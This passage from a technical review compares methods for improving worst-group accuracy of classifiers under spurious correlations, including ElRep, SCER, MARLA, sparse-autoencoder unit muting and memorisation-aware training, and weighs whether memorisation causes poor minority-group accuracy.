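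Φ is the matrix of last-layer features for a batch of images, one image per row. Its singular values σ_k measure how strongly the features vary along separate directions. The nuclear norm ‖Φ‖_* is the sum of the σ_k, and penalising it removes weak directions. The squared Frobenius norm ‖Φ‖_F² is the sum of their squares, and penalising it favours spreading a signal over several directions. For example, a signal split as (0.5, 0.5) has a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for (1, 0). The two penalties are meant to make the network drop the background but keep both the head and the wing of a bird, even though the two usually appear together.

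The penalty, called ElRep, needs no group labels in training, but Wen and colleagues used them on the validation set to stop training at the best worst-group accuracy (WGA). They also added ElRep to methods that use group labels in training, such as group DRO. The table gives WGA, and its last row shows a later method called SCER.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
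| ERM | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| ERM with ElRep | 79.8 | 52.6 | 60.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 86.3 | 69.4 |
| Group DRO with ElRep | 88.8 | 91.4 | 70.5 |
| Group DRO, as reported with SCER | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 74.0 |

Most of the Waterbirds gain over ERM does not depend on this penalty. The nuclear norm alone reached 78.8%, the Frobenius norm alone 78.0%, and an ordinary L2 penalty on the last layer's weights 78.9%. Some of the gain could also come from differences in training, since Wen and colleagues copied the ERM baseline from earlier papers. The evidence for the penalty is stronger on CelebA, where the same three controls scored between 43.9% and 44.8% and only the combined penalty improved on ERM.

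The formula does not distinguish a background from a bird. When Wen and colleagues strengthened either term on CelebA, accuracy rose for blond men and blond women and fell for both non-blond groups. When they cut the non-blond groups to about 1%, the trend reversed. The penalty therefore seems to favour the rarer class, which would help blond men without making the network ignore gender. In their simulation, adding the second penalty to the first reduced the share of useful features set to zero from 49% to 35%, but it also reduced the share of spurious features set to zero from 68% to 56%.

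SCER does distinguish the two, because it uses group labels in training. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compute the average feature vector of every group. The difference between ducks on water and ducks on land gives a spurious direction Δ_spur, and the difference between ducks and sparrows on the same background gives a core direction Δ_core. The loss is

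L_total = L_groupDRO + λ_spur L_spur − λ_core L_core

L_spur = (1/m) Σ_j (β_j · Δ_spur) / √(β_jᵀ Σ β_j)

where m is the number of classes, β_j holds the last layer's weights for class j, and Σ under the root is the covariance matrix of the features. L_core has the same form with Δ_core. The root is the standard deviation of the score for class j, so L_spur measures how many standard deviations the score moves when only the background changes.

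The formula comes from an idealised two-class problem with normally distributed features and almost no minority examples. If changing the background moves the score by s standard deviations and changing the bird moves it by c, the worst-group error is usually Φ((s − c)/2), where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 3 and c = 2, the error is 69%. Reducing s to 1 lowers it to 31%.

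The penalty as printed departs from this theory in two ways. It takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the group differences, which discards their direction. It also averages over classes. Training a two-class network with cross-entropy pushes the two weight vectors in opposite directions, so their terms would largely cancel.

Because SCER builds on group DRO, its penalty should be judged by what it adds to group DRO. On coloured digits where 95% of the colours match the label, WGA was 70.7% with neither penalty term, 71.6% with either one and 72.8% with both. The much larger gain on Waterbirds, 12.6 points, is relative to a weak baseline, since Sagawa and colleagues had already reached about 91% with well-regularised group DRO. SCER improves most on group DRO where exceptions are scarcest. It scored 56.0% against group DRO's 38.7% when 99% of the colours matched, and 59.6% against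 44.1% when one group was missing from training.

### A correction confined to a few directions

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, neither penalise nor mute anything. Their method, MARLA, acts after training and adds a small correction to the classifier:

1. Train by ERM on 80% of the training set and hold back the other 20%.
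2. For each held-back image i, find the probability p_i that the network gives to the correct label, and weight the image in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p_i)).
3. Compute the weighted covariance of the features and take its k leading directions, V_k.
4. Learn a small matrix A, starting from zero, that changes the scores from f(x) to f(x) + Aᵀ V_kᵀ e(x), where e(x) holds the image's features.

With γ = 4, an image the network gives a probability of 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one it gives 0.99. The exceptions therefore strongly influence which directions the method selects. The network has never trained on the held-back images, so it can't have memorised them. On Waterbirds, however, they would include only about 11 waterbirds on land.

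The limit on k takes the place of a penalty term. With two classes, any change to the last layer amounts to adding one vector to its weights, and k restricts the directions that vector can take. When Gourabathina and colleagues fine-tuned the whole last layer instead, WGA on Waterbirds was 82.0%, compared with 90.1% for MARLA. On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, full last-layer fine-tuning reached 56.4% and MARLA 75.3%. In a synthetic test, the correction worked only once k reached the number of hidden subgroups, and it never worked with the leading directions of the unweighted covariance.

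Group labels make little difference to MARLA's worst-group accuracy. With no group labels and settings chosen by worst-class accuracy, it reached 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA and 69.7% on MultiNLI. Choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy gave 90.7%, 85.0% and 69.6%. ERM without group labels scored 69.1%, 57.6% and 66.4%.

MARLA leaves the background features in place and can't add a useful feature that the network never learned, so any improvement comes from using the existing features differently. It also relies on low confidence to identify neglected groups, but wrongly labelled images get high weights as well.

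### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

If one neuron responds to both water and bills, muting it removes both signals. A sparse autoencoder may help to separate them. It is a small network that re-expresses activations as a larger number of units, few of which are active for any one image, and then reconstructs the original activations from those units. In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to mute a shortcut without retraining the classifier:

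1. Train the autoencoder on the activations of the layer before the classifier. Its loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 0.7 times the sum of the units' absolute activations, averaged over images.
2. Take a few images with known labels for the spurious attribute, and record the attribute as 1 or 0.
3. Compute the correlation between each unit's activation and the attribute.
4. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero.
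5. Reconstruct the activations and pass them to the original classifier.

The method acts after training and needs 25 to 200 labelled images per group. The next table gives WGA in per cent. Before muting, WGA was 67.9% for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, 33.5% for the ResNet-50 on ISIC and 20.2% for AlexNet, an older image network, on Waterbirds.

| Labelled images per group | ResNet-50, Waterbirds: muting | DFR | ResNet-50, ISIC: muting | DFR | AlexNet, Waterbirds: muting | DFR |
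| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 58.4 |
| 50 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 56.0 |
| 100 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 58.4 | 50.7 | 58.2 |
| 200 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 50.3 | 57.0 |

For the ResNet-50, 25 labelled images per group work as well as 200, which makes sense because finding a unit that responds to coloured patches takes far fewer examples than fitting a new classifier. Labels from a single class are nearly enough, since WGA on Waterbirds was 81.8% with 25 waterbirds on each background and no landbirds. The test sets have only 100 images per group, so gaps of two or three points mean little. AlexNet is the exception. Muting more than doubled its WGA but left it below DFR, possibly because its bird features are poorer or harder to separate from the background.

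Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of units they muted in the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Worst-group and average accuracy rose sharply as they muted the first few units, then stayed level until they had muted more than 70%. They take this as evidence that the autoencoder separates the shortcut from the useful features. The plateau could also occur because many units in the layer are idle, which the sparsity penalty tends to cause, and muting idle units has no effect. Comparing this curve with one for units muted in random order would help to distinguish the two explanations. It is also unclear which background the method removes. If the attribute is "water", units that detect land have negative correlations and come last in the ranking.

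*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) includes a control of this sort. It describes fine-tuning a clinical text model with selected autoencoder units blocked. Blocking units related to artefacts in the records improved prediction, while blocking the same number of units related to mortality made it worse, so the choice of units mattered and not only their number. The comparison measures overall performance, not WGA.

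### When one neuron carries both features

Muting ordinary neurons works much less well when the same neurons respond to both the spurious feature and the relevant one. In ISIC models, some neurons respond to both the patch and the lesion. When Le and colleagues zeroed the most patch-related neurons, worst-group accuracy rose by only three points, compared with about 41 points for muting autoencoder units. The two results come from different networks and test images, but a gap this large suggests that overlap is an obstacle.

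Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the problem in a toy network where they knew where each feature was encoded. The network compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features must share space. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the directions of features A and B. Deleting B's direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of A's squared length. At ρ = 0.9 that is 19%, and at ρ = −1, where A and B point in opposite directions, nothing of A remains.

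A more sophisticated linear edit can delete B and keep A intact unless the two directions are exactly aligned, but it must amplify some other signals by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. In a classifier, such an edit could magnify noise and lower accuracy even if it removed the background completely.

In 30 toy networks with A and B exactly opposed, deleting B's direction reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. Training only the output layer to suppress B also made the output useless for detecting B, without harming A, but the networks still represented B. When Samanta and colleagues restored only the bias of B's output to its earlier value in a larger set of 100 such networks, the AUC for detecting B rose from 0.505 (chance) to 0.815.

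This resembles what NeuronTune does to a classifier. NeuronTune freezes the feature extractor, so the features still encode the background even though the network has stopped using it to classify. The WGA gain is real, but training a new last layer on biased data later could bring the shortcut back.

Training the hidden layer as well weakened B further. B's contribution to that layer almost vanished, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear classifier given the hidden layer's values could barely detect B (AUC 0.511), but a more flexible one still reached 0.722. Much of this weakening came from training the other outputs, because B disturbed their reconstruction without helping it. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background helps to predict the label, so ordinary training favours keeping it.

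Samanta and colleagues leave tests on real networks to future work. SCER would be a good method to test because it changes the features themselves. Park, Kim and colleagues show a two-dimensional map of its Waterbirds features in which birds of one class mix together regardless of background. But such a map can hide background information that remains in the features, and the toy results suggest that even a linear classifier might miss it. The test would therefore require training a flexible classifier to predict the background from the features.

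## Whether memorisation causes the low minority accuracy

Methods that prune or reserve memorising neurons rest on the idea that memorising the exceptions lowers accuracy on new minority images. Stored details of training photographs could interfere with predictions on new ones, or memorisation could let the network reach a low loss without learning to rely on the bird. But memorisation may only be a symptom. A network that relies on the background gets the exceptions wrong at first and can then fit them only by memorising them. In that case, preventing memorisation would not reduce the network's reliance on the background.

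### How memorisation could remove the incentive to learn

Bayat and colleagues argue for the indirect route. In the model behind their simulation, the label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1, and every input has three parts:

x = (x_y, γ x_a, ε)

The core feature x_y follows the label and the spurious feature x_a follows the attribute. The last part, ε, is a list of random numbers that differ for every example, like the branches in a photograph. The attribute a equals the label y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.5 in testing. γ is 5, which makes the spurious feature larger and therefore faster to learn.

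Each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives its correct label. Once the model has learned the spurious feature, p is close to 1 for the majority examples, so they barely change the weights. The exceptions still have almost their full effect, which is to reduce the weight on the spurious feature and increase the weight on the core one. If ε is zero, this continues until the core feature outweighs the spurious one. If ε isn't zero, each exception also strengthens the weights on its own random numbers. If this raises p for the exceptions from 0.05 to 0.99, 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.01, and the weight on the core feature almost stops growing, even if it is still small.

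Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with a very large training set and a weight penalty that shrinks to zero. The classifier ends up using only the core feature when there are no random numbers in the input. If there are enough of them and the spurious feature is strong enough, it still fits every training example, but on new examples it predicts the attribute instead of the label.

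Their proof depends on the assumption that the core feature exactly equals the label. Suppose instead that the bill identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time, that the background matches the label 95% of the time, and that the two err independently. Only the background is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all cases, and only the bill is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. A classifier that uses only these two cues and maximises average accuracy therefore follows the background whenever they disagree. It scores 95% on average and zero on the minority groups, without memorising anything. Real networks take account of how strong each piece of evidence is and would do better than zero, but using the background would still raise their average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss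 on data like the training data.

### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues turned their argument into a method, memorisation-aware training (MAT). It acts through the loss and singles out no neurons. For every training image, it uses the prediction of a network that has not seen that image:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves and train a network on each, in a way that exaggerates reliance on shortcuts. This step comes from an earlier method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM).
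2. For each image, take the prediction of the network that did not train on it.
3. Work out how often each such prediction goes with each true label, and use this to convert the prediction into a calibrated probability, p_ho.
4. Train a new network f, adding the logarithm of p_ho to its scores before computing the loss.
5. Stop at the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and use f without the added term on new images.

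The loss and the calibrated probability are

L_MAT = (1/n) Σ ℓ(softmax(f(x_i; w) + log p_ho(· | x_i)), y_i)

p_ho(y | x) = Σ over y′ of p(y | y′) p(y′ | x)

where p(y′ | x) is the held-out network's probability for label y′, and p(y | y′) is the share of images with true label y among those it assigns to y′.

Suppose the held-out networks predict from the background alone. On Waterbirds, 56 of the 3,554 training images with land backgrounds show waterbirds, so p_ho is 0.016 for the correct label of a duck in a forest. If f still gives both labels equal scores, the loss on that duck is −log 0.016, or about 4.15, while the loss on a sparrow in a forest is only 0.016. Over the whole training set, the 240 minority images account for 72% of the loss at this point. Because the added term already accounts for the background, f can reduce the loss much more by learning the bird than by learning the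 background.

The network f could still memorise the exceptions. Bayat and colleagues use logistic regression to show that a shift has a more lasting effect than example weights. In their demonstration, reweighted training ends at the same boundary as ERM, and shifted training does not. But that shift grows with the size of the model's weights, whereas MAT fixes its shift before f starts training. On separable data, the model's weights in logistic regression keep growing, so the effect of a fixed shift should fade, as the effect of example weights does. Early stopping may therefore matter for MAT as well.

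The next table gives WGA in per cent. The groups in the fifth row come from the held-out mistakes of XRM.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | Validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| ERM | None | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
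| Group DRO, inferred groups | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| MAT | None | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

MAT works well, but group DRO with groups inferred from held-out mistakes does about as well on three of the four datasets and four points better on CivilComments. Much of MAT's benefit could therefore come from identifying which examples are exceptions and giving them more weight.

Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation on Waterbirds with a measure they call self-influence. The estimates were lower under MAT than under ERM, and more even across groups. Worst-group accuracy rose as memorisation fell, which is what their account predicts. But MAT also gives more weight to the exceptions, which could have produced both changes without one causing the other.

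### Why larger networks can do worse

A larger network can memorise more, so if memorising examples makes a network learn less from them, larger networks should be less accurate on minority groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* when they weighted the groups equally in training. On CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% in training and 74.4% in testing. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a worst-group accuracy below 40% in testing. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a frozen network. The best worst-group test accuracy was 73.4%, with only 90 combinations, while classifiers that fitted every training image reached at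 most 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

Under ordinary ERM, however, WGA was poor at every size. A small network can't memorise the exceptions, but when they contribute only a few per cent of the loss, it can leave them misclassified with little effect on the total. Limiting memorisation therefore seems to help only if something else, such as reweighting, gives errors on the rare groups more weight in the loss. This would also explain why strong regularisation helps group DRO but not ERM.

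Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. In their simulation, the spurious feature predicts the label correctly for 90% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorise the other 300. The core feature is noisier. At the noise level they chose, even the best use of it misclassifies about 16% of examples, so a model that relies on it would have to memorise roughly 480. The larger models relied on the spurious feature, and their worst-group accuracy was about 45%, compared with 71.5% for the best small model. With groups of equal size, a model relying on the spurious feature would have to memorise 1,500 examples, and in that setting the larger models had higher worst-group accuracy than any small one.

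The formal argument replaces this count with the squared length of the weight vector, which a linear classifier trained to convergence keeps as small as possible for a given margin:

using the spurious feature: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ n_min / σ²

using the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ n / σ²

Here n_min is the number of exceptions, n is the number of training examples, σ² is the strength of the example-specific noise, and the c's are constants. When exceptions are rare enough, the spurious solution has the shorter vector. Sagawa and colleagues prove that a classifier with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise features, reweighted training can bring that error below a quarter. The theorem requires that no more than one example in 2,001 is an exception, about a hundred times rarer than in Waterbirds.

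On this account, a network that uses the background memorises less than one that uses an unclear view of the bird, so less total memorisation does not mean a better network. The important difference between the features is which examples the network would have to memorise if it used each one.

The ability to memorise does not lower WGA by itself either. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the CelebA groups by keeping only 3.4% of the images, a large network reached a WGA of 84.9%, ten points above the best small network with reweighting. The large network could easily have memorised such a small set, but gender no longer helped it predict the label. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) also finds that increasing size generally improves or stabilises minority performance in a simple regression model, so larger models do not always do worse on minority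 groups.

### A shortcut without memorisation

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026) that a network can fail on minority examples without memorising anything. Each input in their model is a list of d entries, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule called XOR. Neither entry predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them to learn this rule. The third entry equals the label in all but a small share λ of cases, and the remaining entries are noise.

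In one experiment, a two-layer network trains on new examples at every step. With d = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so the network will almost never see one twice. Training and test accuracy are therefore the same. No single example has much effect on the final network, so memorisation by Feldman's definition is close to zero.

The theorem covers the time in which the network would have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, then by the end of that time

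majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

for some large constant C. The network is almost always right on the majority and almost always wrong on the minority.

At first, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow by a roughly constant proportion per step, but the shortcut has a head start of order √d. Once the shortcut is strong, the majority examples have a low loss and contribute little to further learning. Because those examples also obey the XOR rule, they had supplied most of the training signal for it. The exceptions still have a high loss, but they are too rare to make up the difference. The training signal for the XOR rule therefore disappears here too, even though the network has not fitted the exceptions.

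The failure need not last when exceptions are more common. With a large enough constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar found in simulations that the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly, although it kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. They also analyse a simplified single neuron, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This gives 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the right rule emerges about three times more slowly at 1%.

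These results suggest how memorisation could be both a symptom of shortcut learning and a reason the network loses the incentive to learn the right feature. The network learns the shortcut first, for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Training on the exceptions then slowly moves it towards the right feature. With fresh data, this can continue until the network learns that feature, but on a fixed training set the network may memorise the exceptions first. This is a conjecture, since the XOR analysis covers only fresh data.

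If the shortcut comes first, a high memorisation score for a minority image is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show in a simplified model that, early in training, the expected loss is above log 2 (the loss from a coin flip) for every minority example and below it for every majority one. The condition is

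β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the majority's share of the data. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature need only be 11% stronger. Some studies approximate memorisation by adding up an example's loss over training. That total will tend to be high for a duck in a forest even if its bill is perfectly clear, because the network started with the background.

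Fazla and Hashemi therefore compute separate totals for the background and the bird, and use them to choose a tenth of the Waterbirds training set. Ordinary training on those images, with the classes balanced, reached a WGA of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% on the full set. Training on a random tenth, balanced using the true group labels, did slightly better, at 92.7%. As with subsampling on CelebA, a network that could memorise everything did well once the background no longer helped it predict the class.

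### Memorisation in networks with high worst-group accuracy

If memorisation held WGA down, methods that raise WGA should usually reduce memorisation. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, tested this with membership inference, an attack that uses a network's output to infer whether a given example was in its training set. They trained many similar networks, half with the example and half without, and checked which half the target network's confidence on that example resembled more.

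They attacked networks trained by ERM, group DRO and DFR, each on half of the usual training data. All figures in the table are percentages, and attack success is the share of a group's training images that the attack identified. The false positive rate was 3% for waterbirds on land and 0.1% for blond men.

| Training | Waterbirds: training WGA | Waterbirds: test WGA | Attack success, waterbirds on land | CelebA: training WGA | CelebA: test WGA | Attack success, blond men |
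| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 50.2 | 34.3 | 30.9 | 62.8 | 42.7 | 4.6 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 78.1 | 31.1 | 91.8 | 86.1 | 4.6 |
| DFR | 85.8 | 77.7 | 33.2 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 4.8 |

Group DRO and DFR raised test WGA by more than 40 points on both datasets but hardly changed attack success. The Waterbirds figures come from only 28 training images, so 31% is about nine images, and the standard errors are close to three points. DFR's slightly higher figure is therefore not evidence of an increase. Still, WGA clearly more than doubled without any visible fall in what the attack could detect. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with comparison networks trained by ERM, which could have weakened it against group DRO and DFR, so their true exposure may be higher.

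The DFR result is expected, because retraining the last layer leaves the features unchanged. The attack uses only the network's outputs, so the training images must still affect those outputs after retraining. Yet the network classifies most new minority images correctly, so it can evidently store traces of the exceptions without WGA being low.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated a memorisation score for each Waterbirds image. The scores were almost identical for ERM and DFR, but group DRO memorised the minority groups more than ERM did. This last result conflicts with the self-influence estimates of Bayat and colleagues, which were somewhat lower under group DRO than under ERM for waterbirds on land.

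The two measures are different enough that both findings could be right. Bayat and colleagues approximate how much training on an image changes the prediction for it. Zhang and colleagues divide the change in the network's confidence by how much that confidence varies from run to run:

d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

The μ's are the average values with and without the image, and the σ's are their standard deviations. Suppose group DRO halves the difference between the averages from 2 to 1 and reduces each standard deviation from 1 to 0.4. The score then rises from 1 to 1.25, although the image now has less effect on the prediction.

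The CelebA figures show a similar disagreement. The gap between training and test WGA fell from 20.1 points under ERM to 5.7 under group DRO, while attack success stayed at 4.6%. If blond men are the worst group throughout, the network memorised fewer of their labels in Feldman's sense. The attack can succeed without a memorised label, as long as the network is reliably more confident about images it was trained on. The claim that group DRO does not reduce memorisation therefore holds for exposure to this attack, but perhaps not for memorised labels on CelebA.

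These experiments also do not test the lost incentive very well. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided overfitting, and their ERM network fitted only half of the training images in its worst Waterbirds group. The loss on that group's images was far from zero, so they should still have trained the network to use the bird. Yet test accuracy on that group was only 34.3%. Something other than completed memorisation must have kept it low, as in the similar network that You and colleagues used for neuron tracing.

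Differential privacy offers a more direct test, since it limits how much any one example can change the trained network. For two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outcomes of a training procedure M, it guarantees that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, training on an image can raise the network's chance of labelling it correctly from 10% to at most about 27%. Zhang and colleagues found that this strict setting gave the lowest accuracy on CelebA, and that relaxing it raised WGA. This shows that limiting memorisation isn't enough to raise WGA. It doesn't show that memorisation was helping, because private training adds noise to everything the network learns.

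### When rare examples need to be memorised

Feldman argues that limiting memorisation could lower test accuracy for some rare groups, because a memorised example can help a model classify others of its kind. If the training set has only one photograph of an unusual species, that species may never appear again, but if it does, a model that ignored the photograph may misclassify it every time. Feldman and Zhang found memorised ImageNet examples that significantly improved accuracy on visually similar test images. They expect limits on memorisation to reduce accuracy most for under-represented subpopulations.

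*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that some memorised examples do not help with any test example, and that during training a mislabelled image is statistically indistinguishable from a useful image of a rare kind. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features.

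A minority group resembles Feldman's case when its members share something that the majority lacks. If the ducks in forests all belonged to a rare species that nests in trees, memorising one would help the network recognise the next. A patient group with its own form of a disease would be similar. Waterbirds is different, because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. A duck in a forest should look much like a duck on a lake, so the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water already contain what the network needs to recognise it. A network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without any minority images could still recognise birds on plain grey backgrounds. CelebA probably lies somewhere between. Blond men's hair may be shorter than blond women's or photographed differently, so some of their pictures may contain information that the larger group lacks.

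What the network memorises also matters. Memorising one duck's bill can help it classify another duck, but memorising a branch in the photo can't. One could measure the difference by removing a minority image from the training set and checking whether predictions change for other minority images in the test set. The technique that Bayat and colleagues used can estimate such effects between pairs of images, but they report only how each training image affects the prediction for that same image.

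In a separate experiment, they fitted a curve to noisy points and varied how much example-specific detail the model could use. With a little of this detail, the model learned the curve and memorised only the noise, which did not harm its predictions on new points. With ten times as much, it learned the curve only partly and memorised the rest, which did harm them. With none, it had to bend the curve to pass through the noisy points, and it failed on new ones.

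### Which causal claims survive

The evidence contradicts the broad claim that networks fail on minority groups because they memorise the exceptions. The XOR network fails with nothing to memorise, small ERM networks fail without fitting the exceptions, and DFR raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) without removing what the network has stored. Direct interference may still contribute to low minority accuracy in some networks. Nanfack and Belilovsky found that removing the neurons for one blond man usually raised WGA, which suggests some interference, but nothing suggests that it explains most of the gap.

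The evidence best supports the view that memorisation is a symptom rather than a cause of low minority accuracy. This view explains why minority images score high on most measures of memorisation, and why WGA can improve so much while the network retains traces of those images. It also predicts that switching off memorising neurons in a trained network will do little to raise WGA unless something makes the network use the bird to classify the image.

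The lost incentive can have an effect only after a network has largely fitted its exceptions, and only if those exceptions would otherwise have had enough weight in the loss to change the network. In pretrained networks, which often have good bird features already, it probably affects how much weight the classifier gives those features more than whether they exist. Within these limits, the lost-incentive theory is sound, and the experiments on network size agree with it.

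Waterbirds would allow a more direct test because its images are composites. A researcher could paste the birds onto new backgrounds at every epoch, keep the minority groups at 5% of the data, and compare the result with ordinary training on a fixed set. The network could then no longer memorise a minority image by a background detail such as a branch. A second experiment could change the backgrounds of only the minority images and compare that network with one given equally varied majority images. If WGA were much higher in the first network, memorisation had probably been lowering it by removing the training pressure to learn the birds' own features.

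## Comparing the methods under equal access to group labels

Group labels, which identify, for example, the training images that show waterbirds on land, make it easier to raise worst-group accuracy (WGA), so a fair ranking compares only methods with the same access to them. The table below sorts the main methods by that access and gives one headline WGA from each study. The most recent entry is the neural classification tree in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026). It builds a separate branch of the classifier for images that the network misclassified.

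| Method | Study | Group labels | Waterbirds | ERM in that study | CelebA | ERM in that study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | Training | 91.4 | 60.0 | 88.9 | 41.1 |
| DFR | Kirichenko and colleagues | Validation | 92.9 | 74.9 | 88.3 | 46.9 |
| JTT | Liu and colleagues | Validation | 86.7 | 72.6 | 81.1 | 47.2 |
| Muting autoencoder units | Ahsan and colleagues | 25 images per group | 83.3 | 67.9 | – | – |
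| Fine-tuning against a pruned copy | You and colleagues | Validation | 80.9 | 64.0 | 57.8 | 47.0 |
| ElRep | Wen and colleagues | Validation | 79.8 | 70.0 | 52.6 | 45.0 |
| NeuronTune | Zheng and colleagues | None | 92.5 | 72.6 | 87.3 | 47.2 |
| MARLA | Gourabathina and colleagues | None | 90.1 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 57.6 |
| MAT | Bayat and colleagues | None | 88.1 | 66.4 | 89.9 | 54.3 |
| Neural classification tree | Garg and colleagues | None | 88.0 | 63.3 | 86.1 | 40.3 |
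| PruSC | Le and colleagues | None | 82.5 | 74.9 | 89.7 | 49.7 |
| Rebalancing by the blur test | Kumar | None | 80.8 | 57.3 | – | – |
| FairDropout | Nanfack and Belilovsky | None | 77.8 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 57.6 |

"Validation" covers methods that use group labels only to choose settings or checkpoints, and DFR, which uses them to fit its last layer. The ERM scores for FairDropout are the corrected ones, and PruSC's CelebA score comes from the smaller and more skewed training set described earlier.

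Group labels seem to make little difference on Waterbirds, where NeuronTune reaches 92.5% without any and group DRO reaches 91.4% with a label for every training image. On CelebA, the pruned-copy method uses group labels to choose its checkpoints but still scores 57.8%, below every label-free method in the table. Its results also vary more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over ten seeds on Waterbirds, compared with 0.5 for ERM.

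### How label access changes the ranking

Yang and colleagues ran the same algorithms with the same code at three levels of access to group labels. When the training images had no group labels, they gave the group methods class labels instead, so group DRO minimised the loss of the worst class. The next table shows WGA at each level.

| Method | CelebA: training and validation | CelebA: validation only | CelebA: none | Waterbirds: training and validation | Waterbirds: validation only | Waterbirds: none |
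| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 62.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Group DRO | 89.0 | 78.5 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Reweighting | 89.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Resampling | 87.4 | 82.2 | 74.1 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| DFR | 90.4 | 86.3 | 73.7 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| JTT | 70.0 | 66.0 | 48.3 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 71.2 |

Without any group labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is more than 20 points lower than with full access. About half of the drop comes from removing the training labels and half from removing the validation labels. JTT goes from seven points above ERM with full access to nine below it with none. Plain resampling is the weakest of the four label-based methods with full access but the best of them with none.

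Nanfack and Belilovsky compared FairDropout with scores obtained without group labels, where it beats group DRO by 75.6% to 68.3%. That comparison is fair for someone who has no group labels, but group DRO scores 89.0% when it can use them, so it would be the better choice for anyone who has them.

The pruned-copy method should be compared with methods that use group labels only for validation. Among these, resampling the two classes equally gives 82.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 24 points more than the pruned-copy method's 57.8%, and even ERM gives 57.6%. The two studies differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide, but a few points of noise can't explain it.

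The full-access scores are somewhat too high, because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their accuracy on the test set. They call this an oracle, meant to find the best result each algorithm could achieve. ERM doesn't use group labels in training, yet it gains five points on CelebA in that setting, so part of group DRO's 89.0% probably also comes from choosing the model this way.

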